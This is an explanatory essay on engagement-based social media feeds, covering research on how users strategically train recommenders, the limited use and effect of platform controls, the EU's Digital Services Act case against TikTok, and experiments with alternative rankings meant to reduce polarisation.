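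Brown recommends showing people the system's guess, which would let them correct it. Written statements suit this because a user can reject the sentence "you cook too much" far more easily than a weight in a neural network. But she would still have to let a company record her screen for days, and an accurate account of her weaknesses would be as useful to an advertiser as to her.

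## What can users do about a feed they reject, and what must platforms offer?

Someone who dislikes her feed can try to change it by behaving differently. She can skip a video she would enjoy so that the platform doesn't send her many more like it, or like a post she doesn't want to read because she wants its author to do well. Kleinberg and colleagues left this kind of planning out of their two-selves model, but it seems to be common.

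### Training the feed

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to look for this behaviour in 750 people. They told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's tastes. Everyone first listened as they would on their usual music service. Before a second session, each participant read one of three descriptions, assigned at random, of how the algorithm learned what people liked. The researchers controlled which songs the player offered, so the descriptions changed only what people believed about the algorithm.

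Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The descriptions also affected how much listening time varied from song to song.

Some participants may have pressed the buttons because they thought the researchers wanted them to. But people who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't on almost every measure, which is harder to explain that way. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described doing something similar on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much of them. Others used a private browsing window or kept separate accounts for different moods.

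Users' beliefs about how a recommender works make their behaviour harder to interpret, because the recommender normally treats a like as evidence about the song alone. Suppose two listeners enjoy the same songs equally. One presses "like" on 10 songs in 100, believing that listening time trains the algorithm, and the other presses it on 19, believing that likes do. The platform would conclude that the second listener enjoys the music almost twice as much. More data from the same two people would not correct the mistake, because their beliefs affect every session.

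The platform's own changes can also alter how people behave. When X published its weights in August 2026, anyone could see that a copied link counted forty times as much as a like. If a user started copying links for that reason, X's older records of her would predict her new behaviour poorly, even though her tastes hadn't changed.

Strategic behaviour can also undermine methods that infer what users value from what they do. The Twitter model built around the "See less often" button assumed that users never press it on posts they value. Someone who enjoys gossip but presses the button to keep it from taking over her feed breaks that assumption. Her press may be better evidence of what she would endorse than her clicks are, but to the platform she looks the same as someone who finds gossip boring.

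### How far ahead must a user plan?

A user who trains her feed gives up something now for better recommendations later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much foresight this takes when the algorithm maximises engagement. In the model, the user deliberately chooses whether to accept each recommendation, but how long she stays depends on impulse. The algorithm updates its guess about what kind of user she is after every acceptance or refusal.

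One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values a run of calm music at 10 and a run of the singer's songs at 8, but stays for 10 calm songs and 20 of the singer's. The singer's songs produce more listening, and most other users want them too, so the algorithm offers them first.

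If she accepts, she gets 8 now and 8 every time after that. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but the refusal tells the algorithm what kind of user she is and it offers calm music from then on. Suppose she gives each recommendation a weight of γ relative to the one before. The two choices are then worth

accept: 8/(1 − γ)

refuse: 10γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account. She needs a horizon of more than 5. The general formula is

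horizon needed = value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item)

A listener with a horizon of 4 gets 32 from accepting the singer and 30 from refusing, so she accepts every time. Over 100 recommendations she gets 800, whereas one refusal at the start would have given her 990. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, she would need a horizon of 20. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the two options are close in value, although she then loses less from each wrong recommendation.

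Shirali next adds a button that takes a little effort to press and has no direct benefit. Suppose pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 0.5. She can now press the button and still accept the singer half of the time. At that rate, the algorithm gets 10 songs on average from offering the singer, the same as from calm music. Once the button has revealed what kind of user she is, the algorithm therefore gains nothing by continuing to offer the singer. Her first turn is now worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 = 3.5 instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to (10 − 3.5)/(10 − 8) = 3.25.

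The formula also implies that the button helps least with the content that is hardest to leave. If she would stay for 100 of the singer's songs, she could accept them only a tenth of the time. Her first turn would then be worth 0.3, and she would need a horizon of 4.85, only slightly less than without the button.

A user's feed also depends on other users' choices. If enough of the people whom the algorithm can't yet tell apart from her also want calm music and turn down the singer, it offers calm music from the start, and she doesn't need to plan ahead. A user with unusual wishes has to do more to steer the algorithm herself.

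The model makes steering look easier than it is. In the model, the algorithm starts with an accurate description of how each kind of user behaves, so one refusal can be enough. On a real platform, people skip songs for many reasons, and the algorithm may need many refusals to infer what a user wants. The model also gives the considered self full control over whether to start. Maya, who watches gossip in bed against her own judgement, may know which videos to refuse and still not refuse them at 11 p.m. The woman who wants calm music at work may also want the singer in the evening, so a platform that applied her refusals from work at all hours would recommend the wrong music at night.

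### Acting together

Most recommenders also use one person's behaviour to predict what others will like, which lets users influence one another's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had interacted with or avoided content to change what others saw. Other researchers have documented organised campaigns urging people to engage with authors the campaigners believe an algorithm suppresses.

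Fedorova and colleagues study when such a campaign would work. They model systems that find broad patterns in a table of users and items and discard the weaker ones. Suppose 900 readers each rate the same 100 popular books 1, and 100 other readers each rate the same 25 niche books 1. The usual measure of a pattern's strength, its singular value, is √(900 × 100) = 300 for the first group and √(100 × 25) = 50 for the second. If the system has too little data to detect patterns weaker than 60, it misses the second group's taste and offers those readers popular books.

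Some mainstream readers can correct this by rating a niche book higher than they think it deserves. If they raise the ratings enough, the system detects the niche pattern and recommends niche books to the people who want them. If they raise them too far, the system wrongly classifies them as niche readers and gives them worse recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues prove that between these limits some users gain and none lose. They also give a method for calculating a suitable rating, but the readers must share information and coordinate to use it.

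The researchers tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books published in 2015 from what each user had read before. It mostly recommended popular books, even to readers with other tastes. The researchers then altered the records of 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books. To each of these records they added one of ten niche books, along with earlier books by one, three or seven of the niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed.

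Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible, not that ordinary campaigns achieve it. In the model, the protest also benefits a platform that values engagement, because the campaigners interact more than they otherwise would. Fedorova and colleagues add that the same kind of model could describe bots or coordinated bad reviews. A platform that sees a sudden burst of ratings for one author has to work out whether it comes from a protest, bots or coordinated reviewers.

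### Buttons and filters

Most platforms offer more direct ways to object. The best-known test of these controls is Mozilla's 2022 audit of YouTube, *Does This Button Work?*, in which more than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of several signals, or none. Compared with sending nothing, "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations similar to the rejected video, and a dislike prevented 12%. Removing the video from the viewing history prevented 29%, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. YouTube replied that its controls were not meant to block whole topics, because doing so could create echo chambers.

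YouTube has changed its system since then, but a more recent investigation of TikTok reached a similar conclusion. The European Commission found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Commission officials say they analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They have kept their methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the result.

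Pressing "not interested" has a weak effect, probably because each press is only one event in a long history. If a user presses it three times and then watches thirty similar videos to the end, a system that learns from both will have much more evidence of interest than of dislike. Refreshing a feed removes the old evidence, but the system starts collecting new evidence with the next video, so if the user's impulses haven't changed, her feed may soon look the same as before.

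A keyword filter removes matching videos however often the user has watched similar ones, so its effect shouldn't fade, but it misses videos that don't use the word. A topic setting such as TikTok's "Manage Topics" lets the user ask for more or less of a subject. It works only if the platform's categories match her complaint, and there may be no category for videos that make her feel worse about her body. Time limits restrict how much of the feed she sees without changing the ranking. A chronological feed orders posts by time and doesn't use predicted engagement.

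### How many people use them?

The table brings together the available figures on use. They come from different platforms and years, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Control | Who has to act? | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any ranking control except the follow button, on most of seven large platforms | The user | A few per cent at most |
| Keyword filter on TikTok in the EU, March 2025 | The user | About 1.5% |
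| Screen-time breaks on TikTok, 2024 | The user | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders on TikTok, 2024 | The user | 0.7–1.8% |
| Daily time-limit reminders on TikTok, 2024 | Nobody, because they are on by default | 77–91% |
| Chronological feed among participants in the 2023 X experiment | The user | 24% |

The first row comes from the platform workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarised. The second is the 2.6 million EU users who had filtered keywords or hashtags, divided by the 170 million users that Social Media Today reports for the first half of 2025. The figures for reminders and breaks come from *Measuring Risk*, in which Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared what Meta and TikTok told European regulators with internal documents released in American lawsuits. The people in the last row had signed up for a study and may have been unusually interested in how their feeds worked.

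Much of Chapman and Steinberg's evidence reached the public through expert witnesses for the people suing the companies. The companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence and interpretation. Many of the documents are also undated and mostly concern American users. But the difference between 1.5% and 77% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

People may want a tool even if few of them use it. In TikTok's own surveys, between 20% and 59% of users said they wanted more tools to manage their screen time, while only 37% knew that such tools existed. One expert witness counted seven steps to change the settings. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most participants set limits once the researchers had given them a tool for it. Those participants had volunteered for a study and may not be typical, but TikTok's users might also set more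 limits if the tools were easier to find.

High use doesn't show that a tool works, either. TikTok also shows "take a break" videos, and one internal study found that 91% of users watched them for less than five seconds. The company's managers had decided in advance that its screen-time tools could reduce the time minors and heavy users spent on the app by at most 5%. The tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds who used TikTok most spent more than 242 minutes a day on it, and Chapman and Steinberg calculate that a 5% cut would leave them with about 230 minutes. When TikTok tested the tools, they reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

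Facebook similarly declined to launch a fix that might have substantially lowered its engagement metric. A company that accepts only small losses of engagement will tend to keep the tools that have little effect.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users information about recommender systems and some choice over them. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters that decide what a user sees. They must name the most important criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely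 on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

Under these rules, a platform can describe its main criteria without publishing their weights, so a reader might learn that replies count for more than likes but not how much more. A feed without profiling can also still rank by engagement. For example, it might show everyone in a country the videos that most people there have finished. Maya's own late-night history would then no longer shape her feed, but everyone else's still would. Users also have to choose this feed, so it doesn't help those who don't know it exists.

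The DSA's other set of rules applies even if users do nothing. Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess how the design of their systems, including their recommenders, contributes to risks such as harm to minors and to mental health. Under Article 35, they must reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

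### The case against TikTok

The Commission has relied on this second set of rules against TikTok. The table shows how far each part of its investigation has got.

| Date | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding |
| December 2025 | Transparency of advertising | Closed, after TikTok made binding commitments |
| 6 February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
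| July 2026 | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
| 6 November 2026 | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |

Only the advertising case has ended. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's suspicions but does not establish that a company broke the law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, TikTok can examine the investigation file and reply in writing before the Commission decides.

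The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) announced the February finding, which concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools and parental controls ineffective, because users can easily dismiss the former and parents need time and skill to set up the latter. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission wanted TikTok to change the service's basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll and introducing effective screen-time breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

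The November finding is about what the recommender selects. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. A single video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable viewer's mental health. They believe this is the first time any regulator has acted against an engagement-based recommender itself.

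TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how its platform works. It also said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The dispute is therefore partly about whether controls that few people use satisfy a duty to reduce risk.

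TikTok already tries to prevent repetition by default through what it calls dispersion, which spaces out videos on themes that may cause problems if someone watches many of them. The Commission considers this ineffective. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the evidence in TikTok's 2025 risk assessment didn't measure whether dispersion works. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme. TikTok also didn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates.

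Isola's criticism is sound, but it concerns what TikTok has published. Dispersion may work even if TikTok has not shown that it does. The company could settle the point by reporting how often adults and minors each see long runs of similar videos, with and without dispersion.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as viewing time. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. The first demand fits much of the evidence on the gap between behaviour and stated wishes. But asking users also has problems, since most people ignore questions and those who answer may be unusual. Someone who is unhappy with her body may also sincerely ask for more videos about dieting.

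Two planned European laws would go beyond the present rules. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could make this rule easy to satisfy, since a platform might add predicted survey answers to its formula but give them so little weight that the order of videos hardly changes. The forthcoming Digital Fairness Act may require companies to let people turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. As with the opt-out proposed in Australia, anyone who does nothing would keep the existing feed.

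### Control or safer defaults?

People want different things from a feed and usually know their own circumstances better than a company or a regulator does, which is an argument for user control. But hardly anyone changes a setting, which is an argument for safer defaults. The earlier example of break reminders shows roughly how much a setting can matter. Breaks raised a user's utility from 1 to 5.2 on a very moreish feed, but lowered it from 9.9 to 9.3 on a feed that people watched deliberately.

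Suppose half of an app's users are on the moreish side and gain 4.2 from breaks, while the other half are deliberate users and lose 0.6. If breaks are optional and 1.5% of users turn them on, all of whom benefit, the average gain is 0.015 × 4.2 = 0.06. If everyone gets breaks, the average gain is 0.5 × 4.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.8, about 29 times as much. Breaks for everyone would raise the average as long as more than one user in eight was on the moreish side. Letting people switch breaks off would reduce the loss to deliberate users, but some users who benefit would also switch them off.

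These numbers are based on the assumption that breaks interrupt people, but TikTok's users mostly skipped theirs. A default that anyone can dismiss in a second respects adults' choices but may achieve little. Making it harder to dismiss helps more people but also overrides more people's choices.

The 77–91% who keep TikTok's reminders have not necessarily endorsed them. Many have probably never looked at the setting, just as many of those without sleep reminders have never decided against them. To find out what people want, a platform could require users to choose between two settings when they sign up, with neither preselected. It could ask again after a month, when they know what the feed is like.

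The case for strong defaults is clearest for children. One internal TikTok document acknowledged that minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time, which undermines any strategy that relies on them to do it. For adults, the case depends more on whether they can see the problem. A user can notice that she watches for too long and set a limit, but she is less likely to notice that her feed has drifted towards sad videos over several weeks, and she can't opt in to protection against a change she hasn't seen.

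Even a default against repetition has drawbacks. A widow may want many videos about grief because other people's accounts comfort her, and a rule that spaces them out would take away some of that comfort. An override would help her, but someone whom the same videos were making worse could use it too. Nobody has published a way to tell these two people apart by what they watch.

Platforms can at least measure a default's average effect. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Martin describes, TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. Such a comparison should show whether the changes work, but it leaves millions of people without a safeguard the company had built. The control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.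 A single case can't show what the safeguard would have changed. But TikTok could have compared a weaker version of the safeguard with a stronger one, and kept minors out of any group that got neither.

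## What happens when a feed is ranked by something other than engagement?

Platforms can compare two versions of a feed on millions of people, as TikTok did with its safeguards, but they rarely publish the results, so outside researchers have started running their own tests. A browser extension can reorder the posts in a volunteer's feed before they appear on screen, without the platform's help.

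*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The trial followed 9,386 American adults for six months around the November 2024 presidential election.

### Five alternative rankings

Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. Each participant got the same ranking on all three sites, or the platforms' own order if they were in the control group.

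- *Uprank Bridging* moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, according to classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moves down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that don't fit the usual picture of either party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
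- *Diverse Approval* replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, matched to subjects already in the user's feed.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, which means disliking political opponents more than one's own side. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends in each party.

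Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SDs), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about its 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40, though the evidence for this figure alone is weak. The American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the fall would reverse roughly two and a half years of growth. About half of the narrowing came from people warming to their opponents and half from cooling towards their own side.

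The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SDs) | Reported experience (SDs) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
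| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five rankings seem to have lowered polarisation, but the trial was too small to show that any of them works better than the others. Even the combined result is less certain than the sample size suggests. If the true effect were exactly 0.027, an identical trial would have only about a 60% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

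Participants' general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for opponents, support for political violence or beliefs about how much opponents support it. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people who got *Add News*.

The new rankings started between early September and late October, so people had used them for about three or four months by the last survey in January. Stray and colleagues think this was long enough for people to get used to the rankings. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension couldn't change phone apps, where most people use social media, and a platform-wide change would give people a reason to write more constructive posts.

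Authors might instead learn to write posts that score well on the classifiers, as publishers learned to provoke comments when Facebook rewarded comments. The researchers dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments. A platform that ranked by that classifier would have encouraged people to write longer comments, even if they were no more nuanced.

### Time, clicks and experience

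Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and nearly two on Reddit, counting days without any use but not phone use. Relative to these averages, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* cut time on Facebook by about 7% and raised time on X by about 16%. *Diverse Approval* barely changed time on Facebook but cut time on X by about 17%.

The paper's summary gives one figure per platform for all the rankings together: 0.37 minutes less on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. These figures are almost identical to the detailed results for the two bridging rankings alone, so they may leave out the other three. The separate results for each ranking are safer to rely on.

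Most of the rankings raised time spent on X and lowered it on Facebook, and nobody knows why, according to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge organisers' own summary. X's algorithm may have been further than Facebook's from maximising time spent. People may also have stayed longer on X because they had to scroll further to find what they wanted, like the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who watches five vague videos instead of one clear one.

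The trial also measured users' experience. For each site, participants said whether in the past two weeks they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Across all the rankings, their answers became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations.

People who got the *Challenging Stereotypes* feed took about 11% more actions, such as likes and shares, than they otherwise would have, but reported worse experiences. The *Diverse Approval* feed reduced such actions by about 9% without a detectable change in experience. A platform choosing between these two feeds by engagement would have picked the one that users liked less.

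Stray and colleagues suggest that *Challenging Stereotypes* and *Add News* made users' experiences worse partly by replacing posts they valued. This can't fully explain the result for *Add News*, which removed no posts but pushed some further down. The organisers also point out that there was no cycle of user testing, and that news about the other side can be depressing. Someone who reads about a war may report seeing content that is bad for the world and still be glad to know about the war.

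### Turning down the loudest accounts

A browser extension has to start from a feed that the platform has already chosen. On Bluesky, researchers can build the whole feed, so they control both the new ranking and the one they compare it with. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady, who studies online behaviour at the university. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each got one of three feeds at random:

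- an engagement-based feed, modelled on those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post very often

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

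Brady concludes that platforms can reduce toxicity without making their service less enjoyable. But the engagement feed in this experiment did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. A commercial algorithm trained on years of data would probably increase engagement much more, and its users might also enjoy it more. The result may also not hold on other sites, because Bluesky's users lean left.

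It is also unclear how much of the drop in toxicity the researchers built into the ranking. According to the university's account, the diversified feed lowered the chance of showing toxic posts. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the team made no decision about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. If so, the drop is a discovery about who writes toxic posts, but if the ranking also filtered for toxicity, some of the drop was inevitable.

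The engagement feed made people worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. The two accounts disagree about the direction of the mistake, but Kellogg Insight is probably right that users thought others were less tolerant than they really were. Brady explains that toxic posts often attract visible objections, so people who see many of these posts also see many objections. The researchers had not expected this, presumably because they thought seeing more toxic posts would make such posts look normal.

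### Moving hostile posts down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of hostile political posts on X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts with at least four of these features, which made up about one in nine posts in the participants' feeds.

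The study followed 1,256 Americans for ten days in the summer of 2024. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra flagged posts. The table compares each group with its own control group.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
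| Warmth towards the other party, after the study (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X (0 to 100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while using X (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using X (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The 2.1-degree rise, for example, could plausibly be from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects on emotion no longer appeared in a survey after the study. *Science* published the work in 2025, and Northeastern University reports the same change of about two degrees in each direction.

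The 2.1 degrees can't be compared directly with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's 1.5, because Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards opponents, whereas the 1.5 also includes people's cooler feelings towards their own party. Moving hostile posts down therefore seems to have improved feelings about opponents more than the Challenge's rankings did, at least over a week.

Neither change significantly affected sessions, time spent, likes or reposts. But participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group (16% lower), and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% (38% lower). These differences may be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that a platform would lose little engagement.

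### Feeds that people like and feeds that inform them

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) used an artificial feed to test how rankings affect the accuracy of people's beliefs. First, 500 Americans upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short arguments on six topics, including religion, social media regulation and forecasts of events. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs, read a feed with three of these arguments on each topic and stated their beliefs again.

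| Ranking | Posts it favoured |
|---|---|
| Random | None in particular |
| Engagement | Those with the most reactions of any kind |
| Personalised engagement | Those that people on the reader's political side approved of |
| Bridging | Those that both liberals and conservatives approved of |
| Intelligence | Those likely to make the group's beliefs more accurate |

The personalised engagement ranking left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking. They still viewed its posts favourably, and the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that they rated its feeds as more insightful. The bridging ranking increased agreement on some topics, and the intelligence ranking made beliefs more accurate on some, mainly those with a factual answer.

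This personalisation is cruder than a real platform's because it used only the reader's political side, not her own history. A feed of posts that one side approves of will tend to push people further towards that side. The effect of reading three posts once is also weak evidence of how a feed affects people over months.

Still, the result is a problem for any platform that relies on users' ratings. A reader may find every post insightful but not endorse the feed by the informed standard described earlier, because it has misled her. So ranking by stated preferences, as in the simulated Twitter feed, would not be enough to keep a feed accurate.

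### Why did the 2020 election studies find no effect?

In earlier and better-known experiments during the 2020 US election, researchers worked with Meta to change what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. In separate trials, they switched people to a chronological feed, cut reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

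The 2020 studies most likely got different results from the newer trials because they tested different things. Piccardi and colleagues argue that particular content, such as demagoguery, is what polarises people. A chronological feed still shows every hostile post by the accounts someone follows, and Gauthier and colleagues found that an algorithm may have influenced which accounts those are. Showing people fewer posts from their own side doesn't help much either if the replacements are insults from the other side. The newer trials instead moved hostile posts down or chose posts for their bridging qualities.

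Other, undocumented changes to content at Meta may also have confounded the 2020 studies, according to a criticism reported in *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review of alternative rankings. If Meta made its ordinary feed calmer during the election, for example, the experimental feeds would have had less to improve on.

The two sets of results may not conflict, since a trial can easily miss an effect as small as 0.03 SDs. The newer trials give some reason to think that particular changes to ranking reduce polarisation slightly. They don't show that better measurement would have found the same effect from the 2020 changes.

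### Would users choose these feeds?

None of the four new studies reports asking participants whether they would keep their new feed. The table shows the closest question from each study.

| Experiment | What users reported on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Good and bad experiences in the past two weeks | Slightly worse with the new rankings |
| Brady's Bluesky experiment | Enjoyment of the platform | Higher with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed, after the election |
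| Piccardi and colleagues | Emotions while using X | Less anger and sadness with fewer hostile posts |
| Burton and colleagues | Qualities of the posts, such as insight | Favourable for the personalised engagement feed |

These answers disagree partly because the questions differ. A user may feel less angry with a calmer feed and also learn less from it. Most participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues didn't notice the change: 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X. People who are unaware of a change can't adjust their answers to please the researchers, which makes the measurements more reliable, but they also can't say whether they approve of the change.

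The researchers chose lower polarisation as the goal, and users may not share it. Some may believe that the other party deserves their dislike, and even those who want to be fairer to their opponents may not want to feel cooler towards their own side. Milli and colleagues built a feed from Twitter users' ratings, and those users were happy to keep attacks on their opponents. Reducing those attacks may be good for society, but a platform that does so can't claim that it is simply giving users what they want.

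Researchers could test endorsement by letting people try both feeds for a month, telling them how each had affected them and asking which they wanted to keep. A less controlled test may come from GreenEarth, a project by members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to build open-source recommenders for Bluesky and similar apps. Its users will be able to choose feeds like these. Those who do will presumably be the people who most favour them, so it will matter how many still use them months later.

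The volunteers in the existing trials are also unusual. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to contact more than 250,000 people to find its sample, and 45% of those who installed the extension did not make the final sample, mostly because they removed it within a week. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and 62% leaned Democratic. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Moving political posts would change very little for someone who uses X on her phone to follow football.

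### What would a platform lose?

In July 2026 Meta told investors that its largest Reels ranking update yet had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*. For someone who opens Instagram ten times a day, that is one extra session every 67 days. Session counts don't measure time spent, though TechSpot describes the gain as part of a sharp increase in it. A year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with raising time spent in one quarter by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram, according to Axios's *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025).

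Meta earns money from these gains by showing more advertisements. It showed 14% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because engagement grew, according to its finance chief, quoted in PPC Land. Meta reports a 0.15% rise in sessions to its investors, so it is unlikely to share Stray and colleagues' view that a 7% fall in time on Facebook is small. If the same fall occurred on phones, it would more than cancel the 5% gain that Zuckerberg credited to better recommendations.

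On X, though, the ranking that caused this fall increased time spent by 16%. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't all be at the point where any gain for society must cost them business. That seems right, and Facebook's test with borderline nudity also suggests this. X could test it cheaply on its own users.

Short trials may also overstate what a platform loses by changing its ranking, since the benefits of Facebook's penalties for low-quality content appeared only in the long run. Brady argues in Kellogg Insight that pursuing short-term engagement has been very profitable but may soon bring diminishing returns, because people are starting to use social media less. If he is right, a calmer feed could make up for its losses by keeping people who would otherwise leave. None of the four studies lasted long enough to test this.

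A company that changes its feed when its rivals don't also risks losing users to them. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, who worked on the experiment on beliefs, accepts in *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) that a better algorithm has little value if users leave. He and his colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary where a new ranking threatens a platform's business. A rule for all large platforms would make it harder for rivals to win those users with the old kind of feed, but it would also leave fewer alternatives for people who prefer that feed on reflection.
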